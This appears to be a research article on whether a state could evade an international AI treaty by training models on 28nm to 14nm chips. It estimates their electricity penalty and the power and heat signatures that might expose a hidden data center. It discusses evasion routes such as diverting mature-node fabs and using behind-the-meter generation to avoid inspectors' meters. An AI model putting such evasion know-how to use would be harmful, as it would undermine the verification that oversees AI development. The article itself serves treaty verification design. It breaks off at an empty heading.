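# The electricity and cooling needs of an AI training cluster built from 28nm to 14nm chips, and whether it could be hidden

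## Why would the electricity used by older AI chips matter to a treaty?

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, usually in a large building called a data center. Few companies can make these chips, and the most capable models need many of them, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI by controlling the chips. A government that wanted to break such an agreement would need chips that nobody was counting. It might get them from older production lines that make parts for cars, network equipment and factory machinery. Chips from those lines can do the same arithmetic but use more electricity for it, so a data center full of them would draw more power and give off more heat than one full of modern chips. That electricity use might lead inspectors to the data center even if they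 had missed the factory that made the chips.

### How the agreements would track chips

One of the most detailed draft treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures hardware speed.

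The treaty would be enforced by controlling AI chips. Within 120 days, each member country would find every cluster of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and register it. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an NVIDIA H100, a data center chip from 2022 that performs up to 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) in a 16-bit number format. Inspectors would then follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its place in a declared facility. Any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips.

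The scheme is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the ones that calculate, and that probably only two or three of its plants support the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier study from the same institute, puts the number of factories that matter at fewer than 20. It recommends tracking chips from those factories rather than searching the world for secret data centers, since most data centers hold no AI chips and a state could spread its AI chips across many small sites. But it also says that much of this depends on secret production of AI chips being infeasible.

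Other proposals depend on the same condition. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them and found that six would track chip production, while only three would send inspectors into the factories. They consider production controls sufficient for now, reasoning that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips. Their analysis depends on how concentrated the advanced chip supply chain is today, and a state willing to use older chips could avoid much of that supply chain.

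### Why older production lines are a gap

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as 28nm or 5nm. The "nm" stands for nanometer, a billionth of a meter, but in recent generations the number is largely a marketing label. Processes with smaller numbers are newer, fit more transistors into the same area, and use less energy per operation. "Mature node" here means the generations from 28nm to 14nm, including the closely related 16nm and 12nm processes.

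The range from 28nm to 14nm covers two transistor designs. Below 22nm, manufacturers replaced the flat transistor with the FinFET, whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, and chips became harder and more expensive to design and produce. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Legacy semiconductor*, counts logic chips of the 28nm generation or older as legacy products but excludes anything with FinFETs, so US law treats 28nm chips as legacy but not 14nm FinFET chips.

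Far more factories can make older logic chips than newer ones. The OECD's survey *The chip landscape* (2025) counts 244 factories that can make logic chips at 20nm and above, and 48 that can make them below 20nm. China has the most capacity in the older category, at 4.23 million wafers a month (the silicon discs from which chips are cut, counted here at 8-inch size), but only 0.39 million in the newer one. Chinese companies plan to add capacity for another 0.81 million wafers a month in the older category.

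But the figure of 244 overstates an evader's options. It includes lines far too old to make useful AI chips, and the OECD warns that commercial data on fabs are incomplete and that different process technologies are not interchangeable, even within one node. At 14nm, an evader could use only some of the 48. Supply is therefore easiest to divert at the 28nm end of the range, where chips are least efficient.

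Governments could hardly close the production lines for these older chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), mature nodes remain essential for vehicles, industrial equipment, networking and power management. They also supply many of the supporting chips around an AI accelerator. About three quarters of the fabs in the OECD's older logic category also make other kinds of chip, and many can adjust their product mix to the market, so a change in what a plant makes would not be remarkable in itself.

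The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers older chips, but it has a gap, more in enforcement than in the text. It defines "advanced computer chips" as anything from the 28nm node or newer, and its production monitoring extends to plants "potentially producing" AI chips. However, it leaves trade in non-AI chips between members unrestricted, and somebody would still have to decide which of the many older plants to watch, and how closely.

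The measures researchers have suggested for finding secret chip production are poorly suited to existing plants that make older chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposed finding undeclared fabs by looking for signs of construction and for undeclared purchases of materials and machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds on-site inspections and restrictions on critical equipment such as EUV machines. A 28nm plant that has made car chips for ten years is already built, buys the usual materials and doesn't need EUV, which the OECD lists as a requirement only from 5nm down. Of these measures, only on-site inspections would have much chance of revealing a new product.

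The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses process node as a test for export controls because a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, immediately knows which node it is using, whereas a customer can lie about a chip's performance. The test depends on an honest foundry, so it doesn't help when the government that controls the foundry is the one cheating.

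### Power, energy and heat

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it has used over time. A countertop microwave draws about 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt. A single AI chip at full load draws roughly the same, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Running the microwave for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy.

Data center power is measured in larger units. One megawatt (MW) would run a thousand of those microwaves at once. Scher and Thiergart equate the 6 MW demand of 5,000 H100s with that of about 5,500 American homes, so one megawatt is the average draw of some 900 homes. One megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy one such home uses in a little over five weeks. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, enough for about 900,000 homes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 200,000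 chips, required about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 households.

Power and energy leave different traces for anyone trying to find a hidden site. The power a site draws, in megawatts, determines how thick its cables must be and how many transformers and cooling units it needs. The energy it uses, in megawatt-hours, adds up on its electricity bill.

Computers draw most of a data center's power, and cooling and other equipment draw the rest. Facility power is the total. Dividing it by the power that reaches the computers gives the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. If a home computer draws 1 kilowatt and the air conditioner cooling the room draws 0.3 kilowatts, the PUE is 1.3.

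Chips also fall short of their rated speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that a real training run achieves. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent and call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". At that rate, an H100 does about 495 trillion useful operations a second, and it keeps drawing power while it waits for data.

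Energy per FLOP combines all of this. It is the electricity a site uses for each useful training operation, counting servers, network and cooling as well as the chips, and it leads directly to the size of the power supply:

facility power = (total FLOP × energy per FLOP) ÷ duration of the run

Dividing the energy in joules (one joule is one watt for one second) by the duration in seconds gives the power in watts. Doubling the energy per FLOP doubles the power if the run takes the same time. An evader could bring the power back down by letting the run take twice as long, but the total energy would still be double.

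The formula also shows why H100-equivalents are a poor guide to electricity use when the chips are not H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW. If mature-node chips used five times as much energy per FLOP as an H100 (an illustrative figure), the same computing speed would need 50 MW.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. The energy used to switch transistors and run fans and pumps becomes heat, and only a negligible share leaves as light through fiber-optic cables. A computer drawing one kilowatt warms a room as much as a one-kilowatt electric heater would. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly give their 10 MW facility a heat load of 10 MW. An observer who can measure either the power draw or the heat output therefore knows the other. Operators have to move the heat outdoors, a process engineers call heat rejection, using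 chillers, dry coolers, cooling towers or a body of water. They can choose where the heat leaves and at what temperature, but they can't avoid releasing it.

### The argument

These facts support an argument that cheating with older chips is partly self-defeating. It has four steps, each open to its own test.

1. Chips from mature nodes use more energy per FLOP than modern chips. The test is how much more electricity they need for the same calculation.
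2. A training run of a given size and length therefore needs a larger power supply. The test is how many megawatts a full run would take.
3. A larger power supply is easier to detect, because it gives the site a stronger signature, meaning any outside sign by which an observer can recognize it. The tests are whether satellite photographs would show the cooling and power equipment, whether the waste heat would show in thermal infrared (the radiation that warm surfaces give off), whether electricity records and grid measurements would give the site away, and how much computing could stay hidden despite all of them.
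4. A state that evades factory inspection has therefore moved the evidence to the data center and has not removed it. The test is whether inspectors gain as much at the data center as they lost at the factory.

Older AI chips use more electricity to do the same computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt in AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because operators adopted newer chips. It is harder to say how much more electricity a cluster of older chips would need. *AI Chips* (2020), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimates that running an AI application costs tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips. That range is too wide for estimating the size of the power plant a cluster would need, and it combines the effect of an older manufacturing process with the effect of a design not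 meant for AI. An evader would use the older process to make chips designed for AI, so only the first effect would apply.

Whether higher power use makes a cluster easier to detect is more contested. Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity is a useful clue for clusters of about 5,000 H100s, since 6 MW is a small load for a national grid. They add that chips deliver about 1.6 times more performance per watt each year, so the same computing keeps getting easier to hide. Older chips need more power for the same computing, which is the strongest reason to think they would be easier to detect. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful and suggest that inspectors could estimate a site's FLOP from its measured energy use, though perhaps only precisely enough to catch large violations. They also list local manufacture and the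 use of older chips as ways around customs checks. Their method would need adjusting for older chips, because an inspector who assumed modern hardware would greatly overestimate how much computing the site did. It would also require the electricity to pass through a meter that inspectors can read, and electricity generated and used on the same site, known as behind-the-meter generation, does not pass through the public grid's meters.

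Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a covert fab, if one ever became feasible, would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied. This would count against the conclusion, because an evader would be better off having to hide a data center than a factory. But their comparison concerns a factory that has to be hidden, and a mature-node plant can operate openly.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the training run. Three reference runs of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, each lasting 100 days, cover the range of bans in the draft agreements. On H100s at 50 percent utilization, they would take about 230, 2,300 and 230,000 chips respectively. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. The largest run is far above that limit even on modern chips, so older chips would only make the site easier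 to detect. The two smaller runs fall below the limit on modern chips, so the extra electricity that older chips use could determine whether the site is visible.

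## How much more electricity do older chips need for the same calculation?

A chip built on a 16nm to 12nm process needs about three times as much electricity as an H100 for the same training work, though the multiple could be anywhere from 2 to 5. A chip built at 28nm needs about ten times as much, though the multiple could be anywhere from 5 to 20. Much depends on the chip's design, since a good design on an old process can use less electricity than a poor design on a newer one.

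Engineers compare chips in watts per TFLOP/s, where one TFLOP/s is a trillion floating-point operations per second. A chip that draws one watt for each TFLOP/s uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, so the number is the same in watts per TFLOP/s and picojoules per operation.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off. When a wire inside it goes from 0 to 1, the power supply fills the wire with charge. When the wire returns to 0 the charge drains away, and its energy has become heat. Over one such cycle the chip loses

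switching energy = capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge that the wire and its transistors hold per volt. Smaller transistors and shorter wires hold less. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage slightly, from 0.9 to 0.8 volts, saves 21 percent of that energy.

Transistors also leak some current when they are off, so a chip uses extra power whether or not it is calculating. The flat transistors of the 28nm generation leak more than FinFETs, in which the gate (the part that turns the transistor on and off) wraps around three sides of the channel and blocks current more completely. Leakage also limits how far designers can lower the voltage, because a transistor that turns on at a lower voltage turns off less completely.

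Moving data is the third use of energy, and often the largest. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives rough values for current chips: about 0.15 picojoules for one 16-bit floating-point operation, 0.6 picojoules to send one bit across the chip, and about 5 picojoules to read one bit from DRAM, the separate memory chips that hold the model. Fetching one 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it. A chip can be efficient only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

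Epoch AI's summary of that paper gives the H100's efficiency as about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, or 0.7 picojoules per operation at full speed. Arithmetic would then use only around a fifth of the H100's energy, and the rest would go to data movement, control circuits and leakage.

A newer process mostly reduces switching energy and, with the change to FinFETs, leakage. It does little to reduce the energy used by DRAM, which manufacturers make on separate production lines. *Defying Moore*, a study of older-node AI chips in Communications of the ACM, notes that connections for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM in most AI chips, exist even at 16nm. An evader could therefore pair an old processor with modern memory, but the memory would be hard to get. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that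 China could not yet make HBM reliably and had stockpiled it from Samsung.

### What a newer node saves

TSMC's annual report for 2025 compares the power that similar chips use at each node. The first three columns below come from that report, and the last column shows each node's power divided by the power at 5nm.

| Node | Supply voltage | Relative chip power (55nm = 1) | Multiple of 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|
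| 28nm | 0.9 V | 0.3 | 13.6 |
| 16nm/12nm | 0.8 V | 0.07 | 3.2 |
| 7nm | 0.75 V | 0.034 | 1.5 |
| 5nm | 0.75 V | 0.022 | 1 |
| 3nm | 0.75 V | 0.015 | 0.7 |

The largest drop in power, by a factor of 4.3, comes between 28nm and 16nm, within the mature range. Lower voltage explains a factor of only about 1.3, so smaller capacitance and lower leakage must account for the remaining factor of 3.4. From 7nm on, the voltage stays at 0.75 volts, which is one reason each new generation saves less than the move to FinFETs at 16nm did.

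The H100 belongs to the 5nm family, so these values suggest that 16nm and 12nm chips need about 3 times as much electricity as the H100 for the same calculation, and 28nm chips about 14 times as much. TSMC's other statements give similar figures, though they don't agree exactly. StatNano's *16FF+ (FinFET Plus)* (2016) reproduces a product description that lists 70 percent less power at 16nm than at 28nm. For the step from 16nm to 7nm, TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* gives a saving of 55 percent, while its earlier *2018 Annual Report* gives 65 percent. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* gives a saving of 30 percent from 7nm to 5nm. Multiplying the steps together, using the lower figure of 55 percent, gives multiples of 3.2 for 16nm and 10.6 for 28nm, both relative to 5nm.

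TSMC has an obvious interest in making its new processes look good. *Defying Moore* instead uses scaling equations from academic work, under which a 12nm chip uses 2.3 times as much power as a 5nm chip and a 16nm chip uses 3.0 times as much. These multiples are slightly lower than the ones based on TSMC's figures.

An evader might also have to use a foundry other than TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* lists 28nm production at all three companies, 12nm production at GlobalFoundries, and 14nm production at SMIC and, in small volumes, at UMC. Their processes differ from TSMC's. The 12nm process that UMC and Intel plan to introduce in 2027 should use 20 percent less power than UMC's current 14nm process, so differences of that size are normal even between adjacent processes in the 16nm to 12nm group.

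### What real chips achieved

Foundry figures describe what a process makes possible. Finished chips show how much of that potential companies achieved and how much they gained from better design. The table uses the makers' published ratings for power and peak speed. Rated power is the maximum the cooling system has to handle, and a chip can draw less in use.

| Chip | Node | Rated power | Peak TFLOP/s (16-bit unless noted) | Watts per TFLOP/s |
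|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA M40 (2015) | 28nm | 250 W | 7 (32-bit) | 36 |
| Google TPU v1 (2015) | 28nm | 75 W | 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations | 0.8, for integers only |
| NVIDIA P100 (2016) | 16nm | 300 W | 21 | 14 |
| Google TPU v3 (2018) | 16nm | 450 W | 123 | 3.7 |
| Groq TSP (2020) | 14nm | about 275 W | 188 | 1.5 |
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 12nm | 300 W | 125 | 2.4 |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 7nm | 400 W | 312 | 1.3 |
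| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 5nm family | 700 W | 990 | 0.7 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, in the GB200 | 5nm family | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 3nm chips of 2026 (estimate) | 3nm | – | – | about 0.3 |

SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* gives the power ratings for the H100 and the Blackwell chip. The last row is a calculation that applies TSMC's power saving between 5nm and 3nm to the Blackwell chip, assuming no change in design.

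The P100 and the V100 show how much a chip's design affects its efficiency. NVIDIA released them a year apart with the same power rating. The P100 uses a 16nm process and the V100 a 12nm one, which TSMC's *Power, Performance, Area (PPA) and Value Optimized* treats as one family. Yet the V100 does nearly six times as many 16-bit operations per watt. The newer process accounts for a factor of about 1.3, according to the scaling equations in *Defying Moore*, and the design accounts for the remaining factor of more than 4.

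Most of that came from matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. The P100 did this as a long series of small multiplications and had to fetch instructions and numbers for each one. A Tensor Core multiplies two small blocks of numbers in one step, so it uses each number it fetches in several multiplications, and the chip uses far less energy to move data. Google's TPU v3, also at 16nm, has much larger matrix units.

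Number formats also affect how much electricity a calculation needs. The P100 works twice as fast in 16-bit numbers as in 32-bit numbers, because the shorter format needs less circuitry and less data. The H100 doubles the speed again by going down to 8 bits. Anyone can now build these formats, like matrix units, into a chip at any node. An evader designing a new 12nm chip in 2026 would therefore start from the V100's design or something better, rather than the P100's.

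After the V100, efficiency followed the manufacturing process quite closely. Watts per TFLOP/s fell by a factor of 3.4 from the V100 to the H100, close to the 3.2 predicted from TSMC's figures for the two nodes. The match is partly luck, since NVIDIA also changed the design and raised the clock speed, but it supports a multiple of about 3 for the 16nm to 12nm group.

The evidence for 28nm is weaker, because hardly anyone designed a training chip for that node after matrix units became standard. The M40 is 50 times worse than the H100 in the table, mostly because it has no matrix units and no fast 16-bit mode. It also supports TSMC's ratios less than it seems to. The M40 and the 16nm P100 can be compared only in 32-bit arithmetic, where the M40 needs about 36 watts per TFLOP/s and the P100 needs about 28. The move to 16nm should have cut power by a factor of 3 or 4, but it cut watts per TFLOP/s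 by a factor of only 1.3, because NVIDIA used much of the gain for higher speed and for the high-precision arithmetic that scientific computing needs.

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28nm chip, is a more hopeful example for an evader. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip after Google had deployed it in its data centers. The chip uses about 0.8 picojoules for each 8-bit integer operation, only two to four times as much as the various versions of the H100. But it can only run finished models (inference). Training normally needs floating-point numbers, and a 16-bit floating-point multiplier uses several times the energy of an 8-bit integer one. If we roughly assume that switching to floating point multiplies the energy per operation by four to six, a 28nm training chip with a similar design would need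 3 to 5 watts per TFLOP/s, five to seven times as much as an H100.

Groq's 14nm chip is the most efficient of the mature-node group, using about twice the H100's energy per operation. Groq achieved this by keeping all data in on-chip memory instead of DRAM. That memory holds only 230 megabytes, and Groq built the chip for inference. A large training run would have to spread its data across a great many chips, and the links between them would use some of the energy saved.

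### From the chip to the server

The processors, fans, power supplies and network cards in a server also draw electricity. NVIDIA's DGX-1, with eight V100s, draws a maximum of 3.5 kW, or 3.5 watts per TFLOP/s. The DGX H100, with eight H100s, draws a maximum of 10.2 kW, or 1.3 watts per TFLOP/s. The older server therefore needs 2.7 times as much power per TFLOP/s, compared with 3.4 times for the chips alone. The difference is smaller between servers because the DGX H100's network equipment draws more power.

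These figures assume peak speed, but the energy per useful FLOP also depends on utilization, which was low in early training runs. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on V100s that reached only about a fifth of their peak speed. If V100s ran at 30 percent utilization and H100s at 50 percent, the ratio of 2.7 would grow to 4.5. But much of the improvement in utilization since 2020 came from software that would also help old chips, so the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to the older process.

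Older chips are closer to newer ones in training speed than in peak speed, because some steps of a training run wait for data from memory, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten them. *Defying Moore* compared measured speeds on BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that the A100 trained only 2.1 times as fast as the V100, although its peak arithmetic speed is 2.5 times as high.

The long-run trend is also consistent with this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the energy efficiency of whole systems improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, which compounds to a factor of 4.3 over the five years between the V100 and the H100.

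CSET put the overall cost and slowdown of older AI chips higher, at ten times or more, mainly because of their energy use. The price of the silicon contributes little. CSET's model, as *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reports it, gives these prices for 2020:

| | 16nm/12nm | 10nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
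| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

A 5nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16nm or 12nm wafer, but it yields so many more chips that each chip costs 28 percent less. Commercial buyers avoid older chips because the electricity bill soon exceeds any saving on the hardware, but a government trying to evade a treaty might accept that expense.

### Could a better design cancel the penalty?

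*Defying Moore* makes the most optimistic case for older nodes. It describes Galileo, a 12nm AI chip that exists only as a computer model. Galileo has many small cores, each of which applies a simple instruction to a long row of numbers. Small programmable units send data to the cores that will need it, so the cores don't have to request it, and a circuit in each core rearranges matrices locally. These features are meant to reduce traffic to and from memory, where the GPU loses most of its energy.

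One version, the G5, is as large as a single chip can be with current lithography and is intended to compete with the H100. In simulation, it trained models from MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks, 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average and did three times as much work per unit of energy. If these results are accurate, a chip made on an older node would need less electricity than the H100 for the same calculation.

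The result probably doesn't carry over to large training runs. The G5 would draw 350 watts at a peak of 590 TFLOP/s, or 0.59 watts per TFLOP/s. The study compares it with a low-power version of the H100, rated at 350 watts and 756 TFLOP/s, or 0.46 watts per TFLOP/s. At full speed, the G5 would therefore need almost 30 percent more energy than the H100 for the same calculation. The G5 does better in the simulation because the H100 spends most of its time there below full speed. Averaged over the benchmarks, the H100 used 1.9 picojoules per operation, four times what its rating implies.

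Many of those benchmarks are small models for recognizing images or speech, which leave much of a GPU idle, while a large language model keeps it busier. At the 50 percent utilization that Scher and colleagues assume, a chip that never waited for data could save at most half of the H100's energy, and Galileo's higher consumption at full speed would cancel part of that saving. On BERT, the closest of the benchmarks to a modern language model, the G5 trained more slowly than the H100. *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit numbers, which a 12nm chip could also adopt.

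The simulation also covers only one machine, so it leaves out the network that would join thousands of chips. It models the G5 with 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and assumes that each memory stack and its controller draw only 6 watts. Someone would still have to write the software, which the study calls a significant hurdle.

A second calculation in *Defying Moore* is easier to accept. It asks how much faster the same chip design would run if a foundry moved it from 12nm to 3nm and kept its size. The study divides the running time of a program into a share limited by memory, a share limited by arithmetic and a share limited by delays, and speeds up each by a different amount:

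speedup = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ 1 + arithmetic share ÷ 14.5 + delay share ÷ s)

The memory share gains nothing, because both chips can use the same memory. Arithmetic gains a factor of 14.5, because the newer chip has 6.7 times as many circuits and they run about 2.2 times as fast. The gain for delays, s, is uncertain, but a middle assumption is 2.6. For language models, the study uses shares of 26 percent for memory, 64 percent for arithmetic and 10 percent for delays, which gives an overall gain of 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039), or about 2.9. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would not raise this much, since the program would still wait for memory.

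This result is for speed, and it would translate directly into energy only if both chips drew the same power. It also leaves out the faster memory that real 3nm chips have. Still, it helps explain why cutting the energy per switch to a quarter or a fifth doesn't make training four or five times better.

TweakTown's *China says its homegrown 14nm chips rival NVIDIA's 4nm chips* reports a bolder claim by Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. He described a processor with 14nm logic bonded directly onto 18nm DRAM, running at 120 TFLOP/s with an efficiency of 2 TFLOP/s per watt. That would be 0.5 watts per TFLOP/s, better than an H100 and level with Blackwell.

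The idea behind it is sound. Stacking the logic on the memory shortens the path that data travels, and *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the energy needed to send a bit off a chip at 1 to 10 picojoules. But Wei gave few specifications, and the report does not mention the number format. If the 120 trillion operations were 8-bit ones, the chip would be much less remarkable. If a 16-bit operation takes 0.15 picojoules on a current chip, TSMC's ratio implies about 0.48 picojoules at 14nm, so the arithmetic alone would use nearly all of the 0.5 picojoules that Wei's figure allows. The 0.15 is only approximate, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it does suggest that 2 TFLOP/s per watt is a best case or refers to a shorter format. Until someone publishes measurements from a working chip, the claim is a poor basis for estimating what an evader could do.

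### A working system that accepts the extra power

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best example of a company using more chips to make up for less advanced ones. It connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, and customers already use it. TweakTown's *Huawei begins deliveries of CloudMatrix 384 AI clusters in China* counted ten customers, and TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* reported an earlier installation at Huawei's data centers in Wuhu, in Anhui province. Huawei's paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), covers inference with DeepSeek's language models on the system, not training.

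The Ascend 910C is a 7nm chip, so it is outside the mature range. Patel and colleagues found that most of its silicon came from TSMC, which Huawei reached through another company despite US sanctions. Each chip is about a third as fast as an NVIDIA Blackwell, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as NVIDIA's comparable 72-chip system, the GB200 NVL72, so it reaches 300,000 TFLOP/s against about 180,000.

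Shilov reports in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* that Huawei's system draws 559 kW and NVIDIA's draws 145 kW, including networking. Huawei's system therefore needs 2.3 times as much electricity per TFLOP/s. Patel and colleagues put the figure at 2.5 but don't consider it a serious handicap in China, which has plenty of electricity and a shortage of advanced chips. An evader that made its own mature-node chips would be in a similar position, but it would also have to hide its electricity use.

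By TSMC's figures, moving from 7nm to 5nm should cut the electricity needed for the same calculation by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, so something else makes Huawei's system at least another 1.5 times less efficient. Part of that may come from the chip's design, and part comes from the network. Slower chips have to exchange data with a larger number of other chips to do the same job, and Huawei connected its 384 chips with 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. A cluster of 12nm or 28nm chips would need even more chips to reach the same computing speed, so this problem would be worse.

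### The penalty

The table gives the electricity that mature-node chips would need for each useful training operation, as a multiple of what newer chips need. It assumes a chip designed for AI training, with matrix units and 16-bit numbers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm to 12nm, against an H100 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 28nm, against an H100 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 16nm to 12nm, against 3nm chips of 2026 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
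| 28nm, against 3nm chips of 2026 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

For 16nm to 12nm, the low value is close to the figures from Groq's chip and the academic scaling equations. TSMC's ratio and the V100 servers support the middle value. The high value is TSMC's ratio multiplied by the additional factor of 1.5 that Huawei lost. The evidence for this row is better because companies have built and sold training chips at these nodes.

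The 28nm row relies more on calculation. Its low value accounts for Google's first TPU and the P100's small gain over the M40. TSMC's step-by-step savings imply a value of ten, and the high value again adds Huawei's 1.5, here to TSMC's larger ratio of 13.6. The comparison with the newest chips doubles every value because 3nm chips are estimated to need about half as many watts per TFLOP/s as the H100.

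An evader could move its cluster toward the low values by running the chips more slowly. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and switching energy falls with the square of the voltage. At 0.7 volts instead of 0.9, a 28nm chip would use 40 percent less energy per switch, though leakage would offset some of the saving. For example, the low-power version of the H100 is about a quarter slower than the full-power version and uses half as much power. The same run would then need more chips, which an evader with its own factory might accept.

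A DGX H100 at 50 percent utilization uses about 2.6 picojoules per useful FLOP, before cooling. Multiplying that by the older chips' energy penalties gives about 8 picojoules for a 16nm to 12nm cluster, with a range of 5 to 13, and about 26 for a 28nm cluster, with a range of 13 to 52.

The efficiency gap between old and new chips will keep widening. According to 3DTested's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*, each major generation uses about 30 percent less power than the one before, and TSMC plans the second generation after 3nm for 2028. Cheating with old chips will therefore become less and less attractive compared with smuggling new ones. But an old cluster won't become any easier to find, because a 12nm chip will draw the same power in 2028 as it does now.

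## How many megawatts would a full training run take?

On 12nm chips, a 100-day training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 MW, a run of 10^25 FLOP about 17 MW, and a run of 10^27 FLOP about 1.7 GW. These figures are based on the electricity OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, when its chips ran at only a fifth of their rated speed. Better software could halve the power needed. Chips made at 28nm would need about 3.3 MW, 33 MW and 3.3 GW even with good software.

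### GPT-3 as a measured case

The developer chooses two of the three quantities in the power formula, the total FLOP and the length of the run. The third, energy per FLOP, has to be measured, and few companies have published measurements.

GPT-3 is the best case for a mature node, because OpenAI trained it on NVIDIA's V100, a 12nm chip, and measured the results. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the details. The cluster had 10,000 chips and ran for 14.8 days, or 355 hours. Each chip, with its share of the server's memory, fans and network, drew 330 watts on average. The data center's PUE was 1.10. Multiplying these together gives the energy:

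10,000 chips × 0.33 kW × 355 hours × 1.10 = 1,289 MWh

The paper's total of 1,287 MWh includes the PUE, since the result without it would be about 1,170 MWh. Ten thousand chips averaging 24.6 trillion operations a second each would perform 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP in 14.8 days, close to the published count of 3.14 × 10^23.

Later surveys have made it less clear which energy figures already include PUE. A table in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) lists 1,287 MWh for GPT-3. That figure includes cooling, because multiplying it by the listed emissions rate of the grid gives 552 tonnes, which is the table's emissions figure after multiplying by PUE. But the table also lists 502 tonnes before PUE, which wrongly implies that the 1,287 MWh excludes cooling. The 433 MWh listed for BLOOM, another language model, does exclude it, so comparing the two energy figures directly slightly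 overstates how much more GPT-3 used.

Using 1,287 MWh for 314 × 10^21 FLOP works out to 4.1 MWh per 10^21 FLOP, or 14.8 picojoules per operation. Without cooling, the figure is 13.4 picojoules, about the top of the range of 5 to 13 estimated above for 16nm to 12nm clusters. The V100s used this much energy per operation because their utilization was low.

An estimate based on the chip's rated speed would have been far too low. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about software for tracking the energy use of training, assumed that each V100 ran at a full 130 trillion operations a second and drew its rated power, which is 250 watts for the version it chose. That gives about 190 MWh. OpenAI used nearly seven times as much. Most of the difference comes from utilization, and the rest from the servers around the chips.

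Patterson and colleagues also report four language models that Google trained in 2019 and 2020 on its TPU v3, a 16nm chip of about the same generation as the V100. Their energy use works out at 1.8 to 2.2 MWh per 10^21 FLOP, including cooling. That is about half of GPT-3's, even though the V100s that trained GPT-3 are rated for 1.5 times as much work per watt as the TPU v3. The TPUs reached 28 to 39 percent of their rated speed. A mature-node cluster has therefore already trained models at about half of GPT-3's energy per FLOP, and an evader with good engineers could plan on doing the same.

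### The three reference runs

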